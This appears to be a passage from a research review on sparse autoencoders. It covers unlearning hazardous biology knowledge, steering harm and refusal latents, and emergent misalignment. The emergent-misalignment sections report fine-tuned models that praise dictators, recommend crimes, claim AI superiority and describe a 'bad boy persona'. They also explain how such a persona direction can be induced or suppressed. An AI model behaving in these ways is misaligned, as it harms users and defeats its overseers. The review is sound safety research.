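Feature absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied how SAEs for Gemma 2 2B represent the first letter of a word. One latent fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell it. A second latent, which fired on "short" and its variants, represented the first letter instead. Its direction contained a small "starts with S" component, and it fired about five times as strongly as the first latent would have. When the researchers removed that component, switching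 off the second latent no longer affected the spelling.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the features "short" and "starts with S" have perpendicular directions and each has strength 1. Two separate latents need a total strength of 2 to rebuild the activation, while a single latent pointing halfway between them needs only √2, about 1.41. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple case where one feature occurs only together with another. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found it more often in wider and sparser SAEs.

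Hazardous knowledge has the same structure, because text about making a virus more dangerous is always text about viruses. In the earlier example, virology is at (1, 0) and the aim of making a virus worse is at (0, 1). The SAE could learn a latent for the aim that points along (0.71, 0.71) and a virology latent that does not fire when the aim is present. A monitor that relied on the virology latent would then miss the most dangerous requests. Suppressing the aim latent would remove virology along with the aim, so the SAE would have failed to separate the two. Suppression would at least affect only text on which that latent fires, whereas directional ablation affects every text with a component along the direction.

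### Topic or intent?

Splitting a latent into more specific ones helps with safety only if it separates harmful uses from benign ones. A larger dictionary might replace a virology latent with one latent for each family of viruses, or with separate latents for weakening a virus and strengthening it. Only the second split would let a developer remove the harmful use. The splits that Bricken and colleagues describe mostly divide latents by the subject or form of the text. For example, a latent for "the" in mathematical writing split into more specific ones, including one for "the" in writing about machine learning.

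Theory also gives a reason to expect latents to follow words more readily than aims. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) models the activation on a piece of reasoning as the sum of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a part that varies with the phrasing and spreads over many directions. In this simplified model, the sparsity penalty subtracts the same amount from every strength and sets anything smaller to zero. Suppose the cue has strength 1, and the varying part has the same total length but a typical strength of only 0.1 in each of 100 directions. If the penalty subtracts 0.2, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, but only about 1% of the varying part's squared length survives.

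Ma and colleagues then tested real SAEs. They picked the latents that best distinguished reasoning from other text, then inserted a few of the tokens each latent responds to most strongly into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the latents. For the rest, a language model wrote counterexamples, such as paraphrased reasoning that did not activate the latent. No latent tracked reasoning reliably through all the tests.

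These experiments did not involve harmful requests, but intent poses a similar problem. People can phrase a malicious aim in many ways, but they tend to use the same words when discussing a given topic. A latent that fires more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones may therefore represent a subject or a set of alarming words rather than malicious intent.

### Clamping a latent for evolution

The best-documented test on hazardous knowledge is in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024). It used the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and counted only those that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. That left 172 questions for Gemma 2B, a small Google chat model.

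Latent 9163, the first one examined as a representative example, fired strongly on WMDP text about evolution, natural selection, mutation and adaptation. It fired more weakly on ordinary web text about similar subjects. The latent therefore responded to a topic that appears in ordinary biology courses as well as in dangerous biology.

The researchers clamped the latent, or held it at a fixed strength, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their refusal latent. They set the strength to zero or a negative value, and only where the latent fired. If the latent's normal strength is 5, clamping it to zero subtracts 5 units of its direction, which removes the feature. Clamping it to −20 subtracts 25 units, which also pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

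The test question asked why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The correct answer was that human activity exerts selective pressure. When the latent was clamped to zero, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 99%. When it was clamped to about −20, the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 99%. The edit produced a wrong answer in 19 of the 24 orderings of the answer options, and even clamping to −30 did not lower the model's score on unrelated exam questions.

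The failure at zero suggests that the model had enough information outside this latent to answer the question. At −20, the model became certain of a single wrong answer. This does not look like simple forgetting, because a model that had lost the fact should have spread its guesses over the four options.

The bat question is harmless, and its answer depends on a basic idea in evolutionary biology, so the same edit would probably damage answers to other harmless questions about selection. Farrell and colleagues measured side effects on American history, geography, computer science and human ageing. Their results show that the edit spared these distant subjects, but they didn't test the rest of biology.

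To remove more knowledge, the researchers clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents at once in Gemma 2 2B. They chose latents that fired often on text related to biological weapons and rarely on Wikipedia articles. This comparison favours latents that track biology in general over latents that track hazardous content, because a latent for ordinary microbiology also fires rarely on a broad sample of Wikipedia.

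Clamping removed about as much WMDP knowledge as RMU, a method that retrains the model's weights to disrupt its activations on hazardous text. It reduced accuracy on unrelated exam questions more than RMU did, but raised the prediction loss on web text less. One likely reason is that clamping makes a large change wherever the latents fire, but they rarely fire on web text.

The researchers also tested whether the latents' directions mattered by keeping the chosen latents as triggers but pushing the activation along the directions of randomly chosen latents. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less hazardous knowledge and raised the loss more, so the original directions contributed to the effect. In the older Gemma 2B, the random directions worked as well as the original ones. The latents in that model seem to have served mainly to detect biology text, and any strong push seems to have been enough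 to spoil the answer.

### Conditional clamping

A year later, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, made a better comparison by looking for latents that fired often on hazardous biology text and rarely on safe biology text. They tested two edits on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has had no chat training. One clamped five of these latents, with a slightly higher threshold so that weak activity would not trigger the edit. The other used ten of them as triggers and, when any fired, clamped a different latent whose automatic label linked it to refusal.

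| | Hazardous biology questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamping five biology latents | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Clamping the refusal latent | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Guessing would give 25%, so all three edits removed most of what the multiple-choice test can detect. The general score covers 725 questions and has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the loss from clamping the biology latents could be noise. Both clamping methods still scored lower than RMU on general questions.

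Clamping the refusal latent to a strong negative value removed the most biology knowledge. This is odd if clamping deletes the knowledge a latent represents, because pushing the model away from refusal should not remove its knowledge of biology. More likely, the biology latents detected the subject and the push disrupted the model's processing. In a small test, the researchers tried to force the edited model to answer a hazardous question, and it produced gibberish.

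Khoriaty and colleagues' selection method shows that some latents fire more on hazardous biology than on safe biology. But the two collections of text differ in subject matter as well as hazard, and the general questions again covered history, geography, human ageing and computer science. A harder test would be to ask the edited model harmless questions about the same organisms and techniques. Clamping leaves the weights unchanged, so the knowledge remains in the model, and anyone who controls the model's code can turn the edit off.

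### Harm latents and language latents

The benign features near harmful ones can represent things other than knowledge. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) examined whether latents related to harm overlap with latents for the language of the prompt. They translated questions about harmful uses of technology into seven languages besides English and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. At each layer, they selected the five latents that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a safe one, and the five that best identified the prompt's language.

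Overlap is the highest cosine similarity between each harm latent and any of the five language latents, averaged across the harm latents. The last three columns below show how many standard deviations the overlap in each third of the model is from that model's average. The early ranges also include latents for safe answers.

| Model | Cosine, early layers | Cosine, late layers | Early | Middle | Late |
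|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.15–0.27 | 0.30 on average | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.60 |
| Qwen | 0.12–0.27 | 0.34 on average | −0.59 | +0.12 | +0.54 |
| Gemma | 0.09–0.22 | 0.08–0.13 | +0.23 | +0.32 | −0.55 |

The overlap was greatest in the late layers of Llama and Qwen, where latents also predicted harmful answers best, but lowest in the late layers of Gemma. Even Gemma's values are well above chance, since the best of five random directions in a space of this size would have an average cosine of about 0.02.

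The harm and language lists sometimes included the same latent, which has a cosine of 1 with itself, but this explains only part of the overlap. For Hindi prompts in Qwen's late layers, the lists shared less than one latent on average, which would add at most about 0.2 to the average cosine, but the measured average was 0.57. Different latents can therefore have similar directions, so a developer who checks only whether two lists share latents will miss much of the overlap.

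Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested whether the overlap predicts side effects. As each model answered Hindi prompts, they switched off the five harm latents at the layer where those latents best predicted harm. Harmful answers became less common in all three models. In Llama and Qwen, where the cosines at that layer were 0.52 and 0.54, many replies were no longer in Hindi, and only 76% and 79% were fully fluent. In Gemma, where the cosine was 0.04, the replies stayed in Hindi and 95% were fluent.

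In another experiment, they replaced harm latents for Vietnamese with the corresponding ones for Chinese and switched off the latents for safe answers. The share of text that was in Vietnamese barely changed in Llama, fell by 5 percentage points in Gemma and fell by 61 points in Qwen. This was again the order predicted from the cosines. When they used safety latents perpendicular to the language latents, the replies stayed in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by 12.4% in relative terms instead of 20.4%. Much of the safety benefit therefore did not depend on the overlap.

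Upadhyaya and Sikdar attribute the contrast between Gemma and the other models to how the models organise safety, but differences between the SAEs could also explain it. The researchers trained their own SAEs for Llama and Qwen but used Google's public ones for Gemma, so both the model and the SAE differed. The edit also replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and a poorer reconstruction could itself reduce fluency. Training the same kind of SAE on all three models would help to separate these explanations.

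### Separate latents for harm and refusal

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that support a harmful answer and separate latents that support a refusal. They trained SAEs on every layer of two small Qwen 3.5 base models and wrote 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. For each request, their method switches off latents that support the start of the model's harmful answer and briefly strengthens others that are typical of refusals. In the larger model, harmful answers fell from 90.3% to 26.3%, and clear refusals rose from 3.7% to 63.7%.

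The harm latents seem to represent more than one topic. For a disguised request about money laundering, the method selected latents that usually fire on text about obtaining drugs and finding private addresses. Of the 25 interpretable harm latents it selected most often, 23 fired on harmful, manipulative or private material. This is some of the better evidence that a dictionary can represent a kind of harmful assistance common to different topics.

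In the larger model, none of the 7,200 harm latents selected across the test prompts was also a refusal latent. In the smaller model, only 3 were. This separation is weaker evidence than it looks because the selection rules gave low scores to harm candidates that resembled refusal and to refusal candidates that resembled harm. Different latents can also point in similar directions, as the language experiments showed.

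Ding and colleagues describe refusal as a signal spread across layers when they explain how they adapted a rival method, but they did not measure its spread. They did count how many harm latents came from each layer. In the larger model, 36.5% came from the last two of 32 layers and 23% from four layers near the middle. These percentages partly reflect the method's design, which excluded earlier layers and favoured later ones.

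The edit also worsened the model's responses to benign prompts. It changed 26.4% of answers to general multiple-choice questions and lowered the score on one set from 50.0% to 45.4%. On safe versions of the disguised requests, refusals rose from 3.7% to 22.3%. Switching off random latents changed only 1% of the multiple-choice answers, but this is a weak control because only about 128 of the 20,480 latents at each layer are active on a given token, so a handful of random latents would usually be inactive anyway.

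The researchers removed most of these side effects by adding a gate, which applies the edit only to prompts that look harmful. The gate opened on 99.3% of the harmful prompts and 4.3% of the safe versions. With the gate, the edit changed 0.1% of the multiple-choice answers, and the refusal rate on the safe versions fell to 4.7%.

The gate compares average latent strengths on harmful and harmless prompts, keeps the 256 latents that differ most, and measures how closely a new prompt matches the pattern. This applies the difference-in-means method to latents instead of raw activations. The clean separation therefore came from combining many latents and using labelled prompts. Individual harm latents still affected benign answers. Differences in wording may also have made the prompts easier to separate. In one pair, the harmful prompt is a request for payments that are hard to trace, while the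 safe prompt is a request for legitimate marketing advice.

### Are latents better than simple probes?

A developer who only wants to detect harmful requests may need only a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, rather than an SAE. In the first-letter experiments, Chanin and colleagues found that no SAE latent performed as well as such a probe. Latents from very sparse SAEs missed many words, while latents from less sparse ones fired on many wrong words. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues, which found that latents do not consistently beat simple linear methods at detecting properties of text.

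Small classifiers can detect harmful content well. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) tested classifiers that read the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Each has 12.6 million parameters, which is less than 0.2% of the model's total but more than a simple linear probe has. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, were 99%, 84% and 83% on three benchmarks.

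Probes can also respond to alarming words rather than harmful intent. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that linear probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat it. On a separate set of prompts, the probes lost much of that advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Ding and colleagues' gate had a much lower false-alarm rate, but they calibrated it on prompts from the same collection as the test prompts. None of these studies compares latents and probes on the same test of harmful intent, so it is still unclear whether a dictionary detects it better than a probe.

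An SAE is still useful when a team does not know what to look for, because a probe finds only what its labels describe. Bricken and colleagues would probably not have trained a probe for base64 that encodes readable text. A team can also check what a latent represents by reading the examples that activate it most strongly. Those examples showed that latent 9163 represents evolution, not biological weapons.

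### How much of the separation comes from the dictionary?

Different dictionaries should agree if their latents just reveal the model's own features. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their one-layer model from different random starting points and fitted an SAE to each. They then matched each latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other that behaved most similarly on the same text. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, so for half of the latents, the best match accounted for at most about 52% of their variation. The mismatches could have come from differences between the models or between the dictionaries. A cleaner test would be to train several SAEs on the same model, changing only the random seed.

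Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the latents. Bricken and colleagues found that latents in a small dictionary could both split and merge to form those in a larger one. A larger dictionary does not necessarily describe the model better. When He and colleagues replaced the attention outputs of a small Qwen model with SAE reconstructions, a dictionary of about 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less consistently than one of about 16,000. They suggest that more splitting and absorption may be the cause.

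Some boundaries between latents come from the SAE's design. Most SAEs do not allow a latent to have negative strength, so they need two latents for a feature with opposite ends, such as male and female. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) allowed negative strengths, and a single latent then covered both ends. In experiments on four language models, this version matched or beat difference-in-means directions, which earlier studies had found to steer models better than SAEs. With an ordinary SAE, a developer might find separate latents for "safe" and "dangerous" and conclude that the model represents them independently, even if they are opposite ends of one direction.

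The latents an SAE learns also depend on its training text. About a seventh of the text that Ding and colleagues used to train their SAEs came from two datasets of harmful and safe conversations. An SAE trained on this mix is more likely to have separate latents for particular kinds of harm than one trained only on web pages. One SAE could therefore have a harm latent that the other lacks, even if both were trained on activations from the same model.

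Still, some of the separation in the dictionary reflects the model itself. In Gemma 2 2B, clamping the chosen latents removed more biology knowledge than pushing activations in the directions of random latents. In Khindkar and Povarova's experiments with Gemma 2 9B, described earlier, suppressing latents for one kind of refusal could leave another kind almost intact. These interventions would not have such specific effects if the latents' labels were arbitrary. The results support broad separations inside the models, such as between biology and unrelated subjects, or between refusing a harmful request and refusing to reveal a system prompt.

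The evidence for a finer separation between hazardous and harmless biology is much weaker. Farrell and colleagues' latent activated on a topic common to both, and Khoriaty and colleagues' latents may have activated on narrower topics. A convincing separation would appear in several independently trained dictionaries for the same model, and suppressing the hazardous latents would not change the model's answers to harmless questions about the same organisms.

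## Why does training on one narrow fault make a model harmful in general?

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, can have much broader side effects than steering or clamping. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues found such behaviour in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. Researchers now use "emergent misalignment" to mean any broad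 harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of faulty examples. Later studies have produced it with bad medical, legal and financial advice.

### Spillover between overlapping features

In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to superposition. They propose that the activation directions for insecure code and toxic content overlap, so training that strengthens one also strengthens the other.

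Their derivation starts from an activation h written as a sum of feature directions, h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ. Training lowers a loss L, and the change in h that lowers it fastest runs opposite to the gradient ∂L/∂h. If all the examples are insecure code, they assume that this change points along the insecure-code direction:

Δh ≈ α d_insecure

The number α says how far training pushes. The reading of any other feature j then changes by

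Δfⱼ ≈ dⱼ·Δh ≈ α (dⱼ·d_insecure)

For unit vectors, the last bracket is the cosine between the two directions. If training adds 10 units along the insecure-code direction, a toxic feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.2 with it gains 2 units, and a feature at right angles to it gains nothing. So even a modest overlap could have a noticeable effect, as with steering.

The formula gives the rise in the toxic feature once the insecure-code feature has risen, but its derivation doesn't explain why the insecure-code feature would rise when a user says "I feel bored" and the model isn't writing code. Minegishi and colleagues did observe this effect on unrelated prompts. They recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations on eight everyday questions as it was trained on insecure code. The activations moved quickly towards both the insecure-code and the toxic latents, while their similarity to secure-code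 latents stayed flat.

### How large are the overlaps?

Minegishi and colleagues measured the overlap using public sparse autoencoders for five models. They picked the 100 latents that best distinguished insecure from secure code, the 100 that best indicated secure code, and the 100 that best distinguished toxic from harmless text. They averaged the highest cosine similarities between each code group and the toxic group. They also fine-tuned each model on each kind of code and counted the answers that a judge model scored as coherent but badly out of line with human values. None of the models gave such answers before fine-tuning.

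| Model | Cosine with toxic latents, secure code | Cosine with toxic latents, insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

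Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02 (1/√d). But the overlap measure keeps only the closest matches, and the closest of 100 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.05. Secure code therefore overlaps with toxicity no more than chance would predict, and insecure code overlaps about four times as much.

Within the Gemma family, larger models have a lower cosine and fewer misaligned answers. The other models don't fit this pattern. Llama has the highest cosine of the five but only 35 misaligned answers, while GPT-OSS-20B has 81 but a lower cosine than Gemma 2 9B. Across all five models, the correlation between the two columns for insecure code is about 0.03.

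The formula can still hold, because α may differ between models. Llama might need a smaller push to learn the same code. The autoencoders also come from different developers, which makes their cosines hard to compare, and a misaligned answer may not mean the same thing in each model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* and found that models with similar overall rates can behave very differently. These are reasons to compare datasets within one model instead.

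In Gemma 2 2B, that comparison supports the theory fairly well. Latents for incorrect health, career and legal advice have cosines of 0.254, 0.270 and 0.280 with the toxic latents, all higher than the cosine for insecure code, and training on that advice produced 297, 419 and 347 misaligned answers, respectively. The cosines for correct advice are at chance level. But Gemma 2 9B gave more misaligned answers than the 2B model after training on each of the three kinds of bad advice, with 546 against 297 for health, so the decline with size doesn't hold generally, even among the Gemma models.

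Spillover cannot explain the misaligned answers that Gemma 2 2B gave after training on secure code. There were 56 of them, compared with 97 after training on insecure code, even though the latents for secure code overlap with those for toxicity no more than expected by chance. The 56 may come from forgetting, since fine-tuning on harmless data can undo some of a model's earlier safety training. If so, spillover has to explain only the 41 additional answers from insecure code.

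### Filtering the training data

Minegishi and colleagues used the geometry to filter training data. They mixed secure and insecure code, measured how close each example's activation was to the toxic latents, and removed the closest half before training Gemma 2 2B. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, a 34.5% drop. Removing a random half left 84, and removing the half that a judge model rated most dangerous left 59.

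The 57 that remained is almost exactly the number that secure code alone produced. If half the mixture was insecure code, a filter that only separated insecure from secure examples would have achieved the same result. But much of the insecure code may have stayed in. A model trained on little insecure code should predict it worse, yet the filtered model's perplexity on insecure code (lower means better prediction) was 1.760, slightly better than the 1.766 after random removal. Filtering a set that contains only insecure code would show whether the examples closest to toxicity do more harm than the rest.

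Another filter uses gradients, which show how an example would change the weights. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) applied it to Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples with little openly harmful content. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. In a small Qwen model, this reduced the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 47.7% to 37%. Removing the 20% that a judge model rated least safe left the rate at 47.3%. Scores on general ability mostly held up. The examples that the gradient filter removed more often included simple programming tasks and records of failed code, which no reader would flag as harmful. Reddy and colleagues warn that they have not shown that these features cause the damage.

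### Crowding or similar meaning?

A cosine of 0.209 is too large to come from random crowding. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that people discuss sloppy security in informal forums where they also swear, and that models place features close together when they occur in the same texts, as Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did. This would explain why the features for insecure code and toxicity are close even though the two have little else in common.

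The results for advice fit that explanation less well. Bad health, career and legal advice use different vocabularies, and people probably don't swear more when they give any of them. Yet all three overlap with toxicity to about the same extent, and correct advice on the same subjects doesn't. The three share the property of being wrong, or bad for the person who asked. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the leading component among everyday concepts runs roughly from bad to good, which would lead one to expect such an overlap.

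The way the researchers selected latents may also have contributed to it. They ended each code example with an instruction to classify it as insecure or secure, and read the activation at the last token. At that point the model is about to classify the code, so some of the latents may represent "this is bad" more than anything about code. Automatic descriptions of eight insecure-code latents are evidence against this being the full explanation, since most refer to things like file paths, user permissions and programming constructs.

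The toxic latents also don't match the behaviour they are meant to explain. They mostly promote swear words, so strengthening them should produce swearing, but the misaligned answers in the paper are things like a plan to start a cult or a claim that AIs are superior to humans. Hunter, in a draft posted on LessWrong, reports that models fine-tuned on foul-mouthed but helpful answers became verbally aggressive but stayed largely helpful. So the toxic latents are at best a rough stand-in for whatever makes a model malicious.

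### A character the model already knows

A rival explanation is that the harmful and faulty behaviours share a feature because both express the same character. A language model learns to continue text by many kinds of author, and someone who gives confidently bad advice in one field is probably careless or malicious in others. Training on such advice may therefore lead the model to answer every question as that sort of person would.

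In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for that feature in GPT-4o. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the model's activations on pretraining text. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice and found the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most on prompts designed to bring out misbehaviour. They steered along each of these in turn and found ten that strongly controlled misbehaviour. Adding the most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This latent was active in every misaligned model they examined, whatever the subject of the training data.

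Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers. A reward is only a number and carries much less information than thousands of written examples, so it would be surprising if it could create a malicious character from scratch. Some of these models referred to themselves in their chains of thought as having a "bad boy persona". These written thoughts may not drive the behaviour, but we would expect them if the persona account were right.

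Training also weakens benign features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the latents whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Many respond to advice, explanations, or answers to questions. The latent that fell most fires most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Restoring it brought misaligned answers below 1% in every misaligned model. But subtracting such latents from the original model often did little to misalign it. OpenAI concludes that the toxic latents drive misaligned behaviour and the assistant latents protect against it. Spillover could produce the same fall if the assistant latents have negative cosine similarity with the direction that training strengthens, but nobody in this debate seems to have checked whether they do.

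*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep characters apart, as well as moving the assistant towards a darker one.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. Training on bad advice or poor security guidance made latents for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation more active, and those for refusal and for being an assistant less active. They selected 126 latents by description and found that steering with 25 of them could misalign a model trained on good advice. Steering with one latent in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Latents picked at random from those whose activation rose most had almost no effect, so steering with just any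 latent does not cause this misalignment.

They then searched a sample of a million web pages for text that activates these latents. The strongest matches included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on lightly edited versions of those pages did not make the models coherently misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another model wrote from the same material did. Up to 10.4% of answers were then misaligned, compared with about 4% when the same model was trained on pairs written from random pages. One interpretation they offer is that the model has already learned to represent villains, and the pairs link that representation to the assistant's role.

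Fine-tuning on human writing has caused broad misalignment in at least one case, though Vetter and colleagues knew of none. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site. The most down-voted answers produced broad misalignment, and the most up-voted ones did too, to a lesser extent. The question-and-answer format may therefore matter more than who wrote the text.

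### One harmful direction or several?

If fine-tuning on different faults brings out the same character, the resulting models should be similar internally. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, tested this in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fine-tuned it on bad medical advice and subtracted its average activation during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to the original chat model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. Ablating the same direction from a second model, which they had trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, cut misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%.

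Soligo and colleagues also tried a simpler fine-tune, training a single rank-1 adapter, a small module that can only add multiples of one vector to the residual stream. The model became misaligned, but the adapter's vector had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction, compared with about 0.014 expected by chance in this model.

The adapter's vector and the misalignment direction both make the model misbehave, yet they are nearly perpendicular. This seems to be partly because most of the adapter's vector does something else. Removing its component along the misalignment direction takes away only 0.16% of its squared length, but misalignment fell by 30%. The other reason is probably that the two vectors' effects become more similar in later layers. Steering with each vector separately produced changes in those layers with a cosine of 0.42. Two directions can therefore be almost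 perpendicular where they enter the residual stream and still lead to much the same behaviour, which is a problem for any theory that predicts side effects from a cosine at one layer.

*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (2025) found that fine-tuning on different narrow faults changes a model's weights in similar directions. Every model interpolated between two of these fine-tuned models was also harmful.

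Hunter disagrees that there is a common core. He compared steering vectors from six misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found three groups: medical advice, finance and sports advice, and foul-mouthed and malicious answers. The average medical vector was at 100 degrees to the average of the third group. Nadaf, however, measured how fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports advice moved Qwen's activations, and found a similarity of 0.90 between the three shifts, against 0.11 for random adapters. The base model or the method may explain the difference. Hunter's draft is also inconsistent. He mentions a dominant shared component before arguing that there is none, and his vectors for foul-mouthed and malicious answers worked fairly well on the other groups' models despite the angle.

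These comparisons all assume that the effect is stable, which Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) doubt in *An Emergent Mirage*. In their experiments, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment immediately, but the length of the answers explained much of the apparent improvement. They also found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures.

### Why the lesson spreads to other subjects

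A model could learn to give bad advice about medicine and stay honest about everything else. Neither a shared character nor an overlap between features fully explains why it doesn't. According to Reddy and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that, compared with the narrow solution, the general solution of misbehaving across subjects is more stable, reaches a lower loss and has more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

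A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose every prompt's activation contains 10 units of a common component c, and medical prompts also contain 2 units of a medical component m. An adapter multiplies a bad-advice vector by the dot product a·x, where x is the activation and a is learned in training. Each training step on medical prompts moves a in the direction of x, so a ends up proportional to 10c + 2m. The push towards bad advice is then proportional to 10² + 2² = 104 on medical prompts and 10² = 100 on all others, so it is about 96% as strong on non-medical prompts. Training doesn't correct this because the data contain no non-medical prompts with good answers.

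The relevant overlap in this example is between prompts, and it explains why the insecure-code direction rises when someone says they are bored, which the spillover formula did not explain. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this overlap in two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. Fine-tuning shifted activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts in similar directions, and the shifts were more alike where the two kinds of prompt had overlapped more before fine-tuning.

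They also tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule while training one model on risky financial advice. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour at an equal or lower training loss. This is weak evidence that a narrow solution is hard to find, since they tried only a few kinds of schedule on one dataset.

Models also learn something narrow. In a model fine-tuned with nine small adapters, Soligo and colleagues found six that tracked misalignment in general and two that tracked bad medical answers. When they strengthened the two medical adapters and reversed the six general ones, 13% of the model's answers were misaligned and 30% brought up medicine, although none of the questions mentioned it. Strengthening only the six general adapters produced misaligned answers 52% of the time.

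### Telling an overlap from a shared character

The spillover formula has no term for harm, so a harmless feature with a cosine of 0.2 to insecure code should rise as much as a toxic feature with the same cosine. If the cause is a shared character, features that belong to it should rise even if their cosines with insecure code are small. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by plotting each latent's rise against its cosine. Vetter and colleagues report that most of the 200 latents that rose furthest had no evident connection with alignment, as we would expect from spillover, but they did not compare the rises with cosines.

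Another test is to keep the insecure code fixed and change the stated reason for writing it. If the code itself causes the spillover, the spillover should also occur when the prompt describes a security course. Betley and colleagues found that the course setting removed most of the effect. This favours the explanation that the model learns a character, because a teacher has a good reason to write insecure code. Nadaf's results are less clear. In his 14-billion-parameter model, the first training step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more with the original framing than with the educational one. The difference was about 7% of the effect the two shared, and ordinary chat data had a stronger effect than either. After full training, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned with the original framing and 4.5% to 8.0% with the educational one, so the expected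 order had, if anything, reversed.

Both accounts place the cause in the model before fine-tuning, so some link between insecure code and malice should already be visible at that stage. Reddy and colleagues compared gradients for insecure and secure code with gradients for harmful answers. In a Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example was closer to the harmful answers than a secure one 43.1% of the time before fine-tuning, slightly below chance, and 86.5% of the time after. In a Qwen model, the figure rose only from 55.2% to 60.4%. They looked only at the last four blocks, so they could have missed a link in earlier blocks, but the result counts against the theory that existing geometry determines what training will strengthen.

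In the most direct experiment, Nadaf had the chat model read identical answers after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. He repeated this for four topics, and the resulting directions were largely the same. He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This shows that directions present before fine-tuning can produce the behaviour, at least in one model. However, random directions are a weak control, as in other ablation experiments.

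In a separate run, Nadaf left the activations alone and instead stopped the weights that write to the residual stream from changing along the same directions. The misalignment rate hardly changed, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the constraint. If training worked by writing a little of the harmful direction along with the faulty one, as the spillover formula describes, the constraint should have lowered the rate. Training evidently affected those directions less directly, perhaps through later layers that turn some other signal into the reckless character.

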